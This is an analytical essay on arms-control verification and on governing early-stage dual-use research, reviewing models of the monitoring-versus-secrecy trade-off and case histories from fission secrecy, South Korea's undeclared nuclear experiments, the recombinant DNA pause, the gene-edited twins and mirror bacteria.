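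Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If an attempt to arm has a 5% chance of succeeding in each round, the other state needs at least an 11% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 10%, the other state needs a 33% chance. When a state can arm twice as fast, the required chance of detection is therefore about three times as high. The stage of development matters because a state that has already mastered most of a technology can finish a weapon sooner, as in Coe and Vaynman's example of a country proficient in nuclear technology.

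They also point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one extra weapon changes the balance of power much less when a state already has a hundred. In this respect, a ban adopted before anyone has a weapon is harder to verify than a ceiling adopted later, a disadvantage of early agreement that Collingridge's dilemma does not include.

Sometimes spies and satellites can detect enough cheating without the other state's help. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement that relies on them "closed". Otherwise the state has to open itself to monitoring, and a second condition applies. Again leaving out the discount, it is

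A + B ≤ T

where A is what the monitoring state could get by attacking or arming with the help of what its inspectors had learned, B is what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and then trying to arm, and T is the total value the two have to divide if neither arms nor fights. If A and B add up to more than T, no division can satisfy both. More intrusive inspection raises q, which helps with the first condition, but it may also raise A, which makes the second harder to meet. The first condition thus sets a minimum level of inspection and the second a maximum, and no agreement is possible if the minimum is above the maximum.

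If inspections revealed nothing of military use, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and it would never need perfect monitoring. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that similar results hold when both states can arm.

The model assumes that both states know all of these quantities, so neither is uncertain about what the weapon can do or how much it is worth. Agreement still fails when the trade-off is severe. Rabitz's theory that agreement gets easier as uncertainty declines can therefore be only part of the explanation.

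### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations over arms races that accounted for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet the United States invaded in 2003 largely to end them. American intelligence could not determine alone whether the programmes had stopped. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear work before the Gulf War of 1991, and most of its biological programme became known only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors could have learned more, but the office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier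 inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at these sensitive sites, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman argue that sufficiently thorough inspections were feasible, because the Iraq Survey Group carried them out at modest cost after the invasion. This seems to be weak evidence, since the group was working in an occupied country whose government had fallen. The evidence that Saddam feared inspections would endanger him personally is better, because it includes recordings of his meetings with officials.

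Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty expected to hear of any new one soon. The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 therefore did not provide for inspections. But conscription allowed an army to expand quickly, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Limits on these forces would have required inspectors. Britain did not want them to see how far its stocks of war material had run down, because France might then have concluded that Britain's promise to defend it was worthless. The United States worried that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about American defences in the Philippines.

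Coe and Vaynman cite the Allied inspections of Germany after the First World War, which British and French officials thought had worked, as evidence that inspectors could have verified a general limit on arms. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives a less encouraging account of the same inspections. Many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods, and the firm Rhein-Metall produced artillery under the guise of railway work. Inspectors had to make repeated surprise visits, which Germany accepted because it had lost the war. If this account is right, a general limit on arms would have needed even more intrusive inspections than Coe and Vaynman suppose, which would strengthen their main argument.

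The trade-off eased in one Cold War case. In talks on intermediate-range missiles between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, because satellites could not keep track of mobile launchers. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either. When talks resumed in 1985, negotiators worked out a narrower arrangement that gave inspectors access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

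Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals resisted inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. Because the method of inspection and the Soviet attitude to it changed at about the same time, the case can't show how much each change contributed.

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, puts more weight on domestic politics. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year and only slightly more than the number of wars between states. The count is generous because it includes demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, such as the Treaty of Versailles. But it covers only written agreements, so it leaves out failed negotiations.

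Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when a rival's politics are unsettled, for example by a change of leader. A state that is sure its rival would cheat won't sign an agreement, but if it becomes less sure, it may take the risk, provided it can monitor the rival closely. Friendly states that begin to doubt each other have a reason to replace an informal understanding with a written agreement, usually with light monitoring. Uncertainty about a rival's intentions may therefore help states agree even where uncertainty about a technology's effects makes agreement harder.

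### Distinguishability and integration

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for weapons that are small, can be made quickly at many sites, resemble civilian goods or share their sites with other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe compare a wider range of technologies by two features. The first, distinguishability, is how easily observers can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how far military and civilian development overlap, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version. A warship looks different from a merchant ship, but a military drone may look the same as a commercial one. When military and civilian uses look alike, an inspector has to get closer to detect a violation.

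Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends on the technology's range of uses and on the cost of each additional unit, because cheaper technologies tend to find more uses. Integration determines how much an inspector learns by accident about things outside the inspection. An inspector at a nuclear plant discovers little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one at a drone factory might discover trade secrets and weaknesses in many other military systems.

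To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a vehicle for one, since about 1760. They drew on existing lists of military and economic technologies and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out components, such as semiconductors, and supporting technologies, such as railways and the telegraph. States had little reason to limit these technologies, and no treaty does. Most would also have scored as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, so including them would have made the evidence for the theory look stronger than it was.

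This left 24 technologies. For each one, a coder uses a codebook to record when it came into use, how it scores on each feature, and what happened when states tried to limit it. The coder then weighs these answers and rates each dimension high or low overall. Five technologies changed category over time, so there are 29 cases.

| Type of technology | Obstacle the theory predicts | Cases | What happened |
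|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Little | 2 | Agreements on long-range missiles from 1970 and on space weapons before 1970 |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Detecting violations | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on early firearms, early rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Protecting other secrets | 16 | Many agreements, relying on intelligence or on restricted inspections |
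| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Both | 5 | No agreement on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or space weapons since 1970; an agreement on biological weapons with serious verification problems |

Long-range missiles and biotechnology are far apart in this scheme. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the United States wanted to inspect both missile and space facilities. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while the rockets that launched spacecraft had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. The two countries then agreed on limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks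 (SALT).

Biotechnology has remained harder to monitor than some other weapons technologies. The organisms are microscopic, most occur in nature, and many have both peaceful and military uses. Harris (2019) explains in *Dual Use Threats* that counting stocks is little help because living organisms multiply, and a small seed stock can produce a large amount later. In 1925, when biotechnology had few uses, states agreed in the Geneva Protocol to ban the use of biological weapons in war, which was the easiest activity to observe. Biotechnology later spread through medicine, farming and industry, so any thorough inspection would also expose commercial secrets.

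The general pattern fits the theory, but there are important exceptions. States reached no agreement on three of the six technologies whose uses were few but hard to tell apart. For early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, Vaynman and Volpe argue that limits were unattractive for other reasons, so neither case provides much evidence about the theory. They also treat limits on airships, railcars and torpedoes as neutral, because victors imposed them on defeated states. The Biological Weapons Convention is the most awkward exception, because states reached an agreement where the theory predicts failure. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for the theory because nobody could verify compliance properly. That is reasonable, but it means that few outcomes could have counted against the theory in cases where it predicts failure.

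The two studies also explain the success of SALT differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe say that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise. Both changes happened in the same years. The second explanation has some direct support, because an American intelligence estimate of 1971 described physical differences between Soviet missiles and space launchers. But analysts could see those differences only because they had satellites, so the two explanations are probably compatible.

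Vaynman and Volpe say little about the number of actors, because they chose not to separate agreements between two states from agreements among many. Integration also does not measure spread between countries, since a technology may have hundreds of uses in two countries and none elsewhere.

### Governability in biology and chemistry

*Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), a book edited by the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker, is the comparison that deals most directly with maturity and spread. It has case studies of 14 current technologies in biology and chemistry and two historical ones. According to the Arms Control Association's review of the book, *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, the contributors rated each current technology as high, medium or low on its risk of misuse and on its "governability", meaning how well laws, professional codes and informal measures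 could manage that risk.

Governability was assessed on five criteria. Embodiment is whether a technology consists mainly of equipment or of information, and convergence is the number of scientific disciplines it combines. The other three are its maturity, its rate of advance and its spread between countries (international diffusion).

Only one technology, the chemical microprocessing device, rated high on both risk and governability. Five others, including protein engineering and the synthesis of viral genomes, had a mix of high and medium ratings. Chemical microprocessing devices are miniature reactors that make chemicals more precisely and with less waste than ordinary plants. Sprinkle (2013), reviewing *Innovation, Dual use, and Security*, notes that a few of them could make a useful quantity of a chemical weapon in a very small space, with no sign of a chemical plant that remote sensors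 could detect. The devices are therefore very hard to monitor from a distance but still highly governable, probably because someone has to make and sell them, so a government can regulate the supplier without first finding the misuse.

Tucker thought that misuse is hardest to predict early in a technology's development. The Arms Control Association's reviewer replied that this is also when risk assessment and rules could do the most good. These are in effect the two halves of Collingridge's dilemma, which the case studies do not resolve.

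In discussing diffusion, many contributors distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can follow like a recipe, from tacit knowledge, the practical skill of an experienced laboratory worker. Explicit knowledge has spread widely, but tacit knowledge remains concentrated in major centres and develops slowly elsewhere. Counting everyone who can read the instructions would therefore greatly overstate how many actors could do sophisticated harm. Tucker acknowledged, however, that people disagree about how much this matters for security.

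The Arms Control Association review criticizes the book for mentioning global diffusion only in passing, although people who want to misuse a technology can go to countries with weak rules. It also notes that other equally qualified experts might have given different ratings. Another limitation is that the ratings for current technologies are predictions, whereas Vaynman and Volpe could compare their scores with negotiations that had already succeeded or failed.

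### Is monitoring easiest in the middle?

None of these comparisons directly tests whether monitoring is easier at one stage of development than another. Vaynman and Volpe date a technology from its first operational use and only note the research that came before, so their results cannot show directly that early research is hard to monitor. For instance, they date air defence from the Battle of Britain in 1940 and treat the next eighty years as one period because its scores did not change.

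The two studies suggest that monitoring might be most feasible at a middle stage of a technology's development, although this is an inference that neither study draws. Early research often takes place in ordinary laboratories and looks much like permitted work. Once a technology is in use almost everywhere, inspecting it exposes many other secrets. Between these stages, developers may need large, specialised facilities that stand apart from everything else.

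Coe and Vaynman provide some support by comparing two steps in making a nuclear weapon. Producing the uranium or plutonium is slow and usually happens in a few large plants. Turning the material into a weapon is quick, takes little space and could happen at many military bases under cover of testing ordinary explosives. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Concluding Observations* likewise stresses that few materials and processes are essential to a nuclear explosive.

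Vaynman and Volpe rate the civilian and military uses of nuclear technology as hard to distinguish throughout its history, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. A large plant is easier to find than a small one, but somebody still has to go inside to learn what it is making. States have accepted such visits partly because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of their armed forces.

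Rockets and space technology, two of the five technologies that changed category, allow a rough test of the inference. Rockets fit the first half of it. Their military and civilian versions were hard to tell apart from 1944 to 1970 and easy to distinguish after that. But the change came once missiles were in military service, a later stage than large-scale development. Rockets also remained expensive and limited to a few uses until at least 2020, when the data end, so they provide no evidence about what happens when a technology becomes common.

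Space technology fits only the second half of the inference. At first, satellites had few uses and American intelligence was confident that it could identify weapons in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit without providing for inspections. During the 1970s, satellites came to serve many military and commercial purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could create an unacceptable risk by disclosing information. Space technology contradicts the first half of the inference because it was already easy to distinguish when it first came into operational use. The research before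 1957 may have been harder to interpret, but it falls outside the data.

Neither case shows monitoring becoming easier and then harder again. The results for the other three technologies that changed category are also mixed. Firearms became easier to distinguish as they developed, drones became harder, and biotechnology was hard to distinguish throughout. Integration was more consistent and never fell. It rose for firearms, space technology and biotechnology, stayed low for rockets, and stayed high for drones. The evidence therefore better supports the idea that wide use makes inspection riskier than the idea that a technology is hardest to recognise when it is new. This conclusion is tentative because only five of the 24 technologies changed category.

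Whether a technology has a middle period of easier monitoring probably depends less on its age than on whether the work requires something large, slow and separate. Missiles needed silos and nuclear weapons need material from specialised plants, but biotechnology had no comparable step. Chemical microprocessing devices suggest that such a period can also end if the necessary equipment shrinks. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be hard to distinguish from civilian AI and highly integrated, although the large computing facilities that train advanced models might provide the step that biotechnology lacks.

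## Case histories of research at an early stage

Individual histories can show what research was like before a technology came into use, a period the comparisons across weapons technologies left out. The five cases below come from nuclear physics and biology. For each, it helps to know how many groups could do the work, what outsiders could see of it, who could have stopped it, and what happened.

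### Physicists and the secret of fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began to think about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, soon after fleeing to England from the Nazis. In a chain reaction, a neutron strikes an atom, which releases more neutrons, which strike more atoms. Szilard feared that someone could use a chain reaction to make a bomb. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He expected most people to consider it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists were unimpressed, because they thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and they found secrecy alien to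 science.

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom splits when a neutron hits it. Nobody knew whether the split released enough new neutrons to keep a reaction going, and very few laboratories could find out, because the experiment took ingenuity, a powerful radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions. Only two groups were trying, one under Frédéric Joliot in Paris and one around Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in New York. Yet both Fermi and the French believed that scientists everywhere were working on the question. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that it might become necessary to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that every nuclear physics laboratory was probably studying fission, and did not mention secrecy.

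Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely, so he thought the cautious course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions. By mid-March their group had estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review*, which had the group's papers, to delay publishing them. The group then heard that *Nature* had just published a note by Joliot's team reporting that fission released neutrons.

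On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would still submit their papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, the authors would send copies to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington promised to hold back its future papers. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all the important physics papers in the United States, also joined. The main thing the plan still lacked was French consent.

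Joliot's team refused within about a week. They believed in open science, and they expected nuclear power stations long before any bomb. If others published first, the team might have trouble raising money to develop nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They had also probably seen an American press release that wrongly implied a Washington laboratory had already made their discovery. In the US government's official account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth mentions only one apparent reason, a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart's longer list is more convincing because it draws on the participants' papers and recollections.

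On 22 April *Nature* published the French team's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The article prompted physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to write to their governments, and official research programmes followed.

There were only two groups, so their number cannot explain this failure. One refusal was enough, because a result is no longer secret once either group publishes it. The French refused partly because they overestimated the competition. Having few groups therefore makes restraint easier only if the groups know how few they are. Nobody was responsible for restraining them, either. As late as April 1940, the US government's uranium committee left censorship to the physicists. By then the government had given only $6,000 for materials, so a threat to withdraw its money would hardly have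 influenced the work.

Secrecy in American physics began with the journals in 1940. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, so that a committee of physicists could advise which ones to withhold. (Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April, Weart to about the beginning of June.) The scheme was voluntary, but according to Weart it amounted to total censorship within a few weeks. The war had changed people's minds, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

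Physicists had already held back a few important results. At Columbia's request, Fermi kept quiet about his finding that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists later got this measurement wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. But people can withhold a dangerous result only if they recognise the danger. In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium because they had not noticed its connection with fission.

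Early fission research was easy to monitor while it was being published, because any physicist could follow it in the journals. When the *Physical Review* began printing fewer papers on fission, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, they took the decline as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible and pressed Moscow harder to take the matter seriously. Breit's committee controlled only what outsiders could learn, while American research continued and led to the bomb.

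### South Korea's undeclared experiments

On 23 August 2004 South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), some 14 scientists took part, and South Korea said that only the institute's president had authorised the work. The scientists started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium, which is about 0.7% uranium-235, and produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium with an average of 10.2% and a maximum of 77%.

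South Korea had also separated plutonium in 1982, at a research reactor in Seoul. Scientists irradiated 2.5 kg of depleted uranium, which produced about 0.7 g of plutonium. They then dissolved the uranium and tried to extract the plutonium. South Korea thought the solution contained less than 40 milligrams of plutonium. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the approximate amount needed for a bomb. Inspectors also learned of about 154 kg of undeclared uranium metal from the 1980s and a small test of chemical enrichment that ended in 1981.

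South Korea left the laser experiments undeclared for four years and the plutonium experiment for about twenty-two, although the IAEA had suspicions sooner. In 1997 the agency took samples from the shielded chambers at the Seoul reactor and found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium. Such sampling was still fairly new, so the agency treated the result cautiously. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge separating any plutonium. Later samples confirmed the finding, and South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004.

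The laser work gave inspectors less evidence. The IAEA asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. It admitted inspectors in March 2004 but did not let them take samples, and it still said that the laser enrichment programme used no nuclear material.

Small nuclear experiments can leave traces that last for years, but inspectors have to get into the right room to find them. Small facilities are also easy to dismantle. South Korea dismantled its three uranium metal laboratories in 1994, so the IAEA could not confirm how much metal they had made. The Korean institute that ran the laser experiments may even have hidden them from its own government. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the Korean institute did not tell the science ministry about them until late June 2004, and seems to have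 thought it could conceal them because the quantity of material was so small.

The government funded the research institute and could presumably have ended this work with a single order, but by its own account it learned of the experiments only after they were over. The IAEA's board called the failure to report the work a "serious concern" but noted that the quantities were not significant (IAEA, 2004).

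The board also thought the case showed the value of the Additional Protocol, an agreement that took effect in South Korea in February 2004. South Korea had broken its older agreement, which already required it to report nuclear material. The protocol extends reporting to research that involves no nuclear material. Under the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), a state must describe and give the location of any such research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls, or that anyone does on its behalf. For other research, such as a private company's, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report it, and only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain radioactive wastes. The state must also submit its general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, including planned research. The first declarations on research are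 due within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, with updates every May. Theoretical and basic research is exempt, so the protocol does not cover the earliest work.

Inspectors do not routinely check these declarations. They can visit a declared research site to resolve a question or inconsistency, but they must first give the state a chance to explain and, usually, at least 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples at a location the state has not declared. If the state can't provide access, it must try to satisfy them in some other way.

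The protocol makes early research easier to monitor because failing to declare a laboratory is itself a violation. Inspectors who find an undeclared one don't have to prove that its work was meant for a bomb. South Korea offers some evidence that a duty to declare helps uncover such research. Its government says it discovered the laser experiments in June 2004, a few months after the protocol took effect, and it disclosed them with its first declaration. But South Korea was cooperating by then. A state determined to hide a programme could leave it out of its declaration, and inspectors would first have to suspect that it existed.

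### The recombinant DNA pause

Szilard had wanted physicists to stop publishing. In the 1970s a group of biologists went further and asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University and others worried that the experiments might give harmful bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or give harmless bacteria genes that cause cancer.

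Such work was hard for outsiders to see because, as *Issues in Science and Technology* points out, it needed only benchtop equipment in ordinary city laboratories. Scientists in the field could follow it much more easily, because those able to do it belonged to a fairly small network and knew one another's plans. In 1974 Berg's group published an open letter in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* calling for a voluntary pause until scientists had assessed the risks, and most scientists went along with it.

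In February 1975 a larger group, almost all of them life scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They proposed matching the safety precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk and continuing to hold off on the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 their recommendations became the core of guidelines for research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their grants, whereas there had been no such penalty for ignoring the 1974 request.

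Local governments also had power over the research. On the evening that the NIH announced the guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a hearing on recombinant DNA. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, and the research faced a complete ban if the board could not agree on rules that the city council would accept. Residents called for regular laboratory inspections and a biohazards committee, measures that went beyond the federal requirements, and in February 1977 the city adopted an ordinance. Several other American cities held similar debates.

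*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* treats self-policing by scientists as a small part of this story. That seems right about the final rules and why the public came to trust them. But the paper underrates how much scientists affected the timing. The pause began in 1974, two years before the Cambridge hearing, and few people outside biology would have known then what to ask for.

The pause was also easy to keep because it lasted about seven months before Asilomar, and the scientists could expect to resume most of their work afterwards. The dangers they feared largely failed to appear, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978. The episode is therefore good evidence that a small scientific community can stop for a while when its leaders ask, but weak evidence about whether it would permanently give up a valuable line of research.

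### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells. A third child with edited DNA was born the following year.

He Jiankui's team was small, but by then many laboratories could use CRISPR and many fertility clinics could implant an embryo. Only the combination was new, so this was early research on one use of a tool that had already spread.

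There was also a norm against the work. In 2015 an international meeting organised by the American, British and Chinese science academies had called it irresponsible to go ahead before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 also barred clinics from genetically altering embryos for reproduction, but they carried little threat of punishment.

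The public learned of the project only after the twins' birth, when He entered it in a Chinese register of clinical trials and a journalist found the entry. He had told several researchers abroad about his plans much earlier, and some of them advised him against going ahead. They had no authority over him and no obvious office to report him to. His university, the hospitals and the health ministry did have authority, but the university said that it had not known. In January 2019 a provincial investigation reported that he had raised his own money, deliberately avoided supervision and used a forged ethics approval. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison.

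The people who knew about He Jiankui's work were apparently not the ones who could have stopped it. No funder could have threatened to withdraw a grant, because he had found his own money. A journal could refuse to publish his results, but only after the experiment had been done. Restricting publication can help a great deal when the danger lies in what others might learn, as with fission, but it helps much less when the experiment itself does the harm. China has since made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo. This may deter others, but officials would still need a way to learn of an attempt in time to stop it.

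### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. Its proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. It could be dangerous because immune systems, which recognise molecules by their shape, might miss it, and natural predators might leave it alone.

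Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* recounts that on 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to any effort to create mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report. A few of them had worked towards mirror life. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists do not believe that anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes the technology as not yet feasible and cites scientists who think it is more than ten years away and would need heavy investment.

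No group can build a mirror organism yet, but many can do some of the steps that lead to it. Some researchers make mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Others are trying to build an ordinary living cell from scratch. BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that laboratories had made several basic parts, including enzymes. Outsiders can read about all of this in journals, but it is hard to decide when legitimate research on molecules or cells has come too close to a mirror organism. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to identify which research to restrict and which to monitor.

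Testing for a mirror organism might be possible. Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* describes a proposal from researchers at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham to add fluorescent probes to a sample and measure how the light from them twists. The researchers have not yet run any tests. The method might also come too late to prevent anything, because it would detect an organism that somebody had already made.

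For now, funders are best placed to stop work on mirror organisms. According to the environmental news site ECOticias, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund attempts to create them, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. The US government adopted the strongest measure in July 2026, with a policy that prohibits federal funding for seven categories of research on dangerous organisms. A footnote extends the prohibition to mirror organisms, as Wain-Hobson (2026) points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.

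A laboratory that breaks the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research could lose its federal funds and be ineligible for new life science grants for five years, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. This penalty is severe for a university but would have little effect on a privately funded laboratory. The policy leaves private research to a working group. It is due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In September, 虎嗅网 reported that no government had yet banned mirror life by law and that scientists disagreed about a ban.

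Controls could also apply to the supply of materials. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Screening could reach laboratories that do not depend on public money, as long as they have to buy the DNA and RNA from a supplier that screens orders.

Scientists differ on how dangerous mirror organisms would be. British government advisers have noted that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on the Kazakh news site kz24.news. But Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, two microbiologists known for defending risky research on viruses, concluded in June 2026 that making mirror organisms fails their test for acceptable experiments. Wain-Hobson, a critic who usually disagrees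 with them, welcomed this conclusion in *More tedium to call out*.

Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can correct later is also hard to apply to mirror bacteria. In July, kz24.news reports, RAND proposed a strategy of preventing anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. RAND reasoned that once a viable organism existed, regulators might not get the chance to learn from mistakes, in which case waiting is the only decision that people could correct later.

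Researchers lose little by waiting at present, because nobody has a mirror organism or a product that depends on one. But no laboratory has yet had to give up this work when it was close to success, so the present restraint is weak evidence of what laboratories would do if they were a year away.

### What easy control depended on

| Case | Who could do the work | What outsiders could see | Who could have stopped it | What happened |
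|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–40 | Two groups at first | Published papers | Journal editors, for publication only | Secrecy failed in 1939, then worked in the US in 1940 |
| South Korea | One state institute | Traces of plutonium; little of the laser work | The institute and the government | The experiments ended years before disclosure |
| Recombinant DNA | A small network of laboratories | Little, except to others in the field | The NIH, universities and cities | The pause held and rules followed |
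| Gene-edited babies | Many laboratories working with clinics | Nothing until after the twins' birth | The university, hospitals and health officials | Three children were born |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Papers on mirror molecules and synthetic cells | Funders and suppliers | No known attempt |

Having few research groups made control easier, but it was not enough. Secrecy about fission failed when only two groups had the crucial result, then succeeded a year later, when more people were working on the subject. By then the physicists shared a fear of Germany, and all their papers had to go through a few journals whose editors were willing to help. Biologists in the 1970s similarly had a common funder. An institution that all researchers depend on can secure restraint more effectively than a long series of private requests, because no individual has to trust all the others to comply.

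An institution can control early research only if the people who run it know the work exists. Breit saw the papers because editors sent them to him, and the NIH could read grant applications. He Jiankui needed no grant, and the South Korean ministry apparently heard nothing from its own institute. Shared journals and funders made early research easier both to monitor and to control, which counts against the idea that such research is typically hard to monitor but easy to control.

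Scientists are also more likely to hold back results if they lose little by doing so. To reduce that loss, Szilard suggested extra pay for young physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves and would suffer from not publishing. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. But Joliot had reason to think that he would lose both credit and money by staying silent.

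### Research that stayed hidden

The cases above leave out research that stayed secret, which was probably the hardest to control. Suppose there were twenty risky projects, ten open and ten secret, and people stopped eight of the open ones and none of the secret ones. The true success rate would be 40%. If only two of the secret projects became known, historians would count eight successes in twelve cases, or 67%.

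Estimates of how long secrets last have a similar bias. South Korea's experiments remained undeclared for between four and about twenty-three years, but nobody can measure how long a secret lasted until it is over, and the longest-kept ones may still be secret.

The recombinant DNA pause shows how much a hidden programme can distort judgements of whether a control worked. At about the time of Asilomar, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that applied the new genetic methods to weapons. Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. The pause did work among the scientists who had been asked to take part, but a historian writing in 1980 could have called it a complete success because so little was known about the Soviet programme.

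Some successes are also missing from the record, because a researcher who drops a dangerous idea after talking to a colleague, or a funder who quietly turns down a proposal, usually leaves no evidence. The scientists who gave up their plans for mirror life are an exception, because they explained their decision publicly. Nobody knows whether these unrecorded successes outnumber secret programmes, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than the known cases suggest.

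## Negotiations begun before the technology was mature

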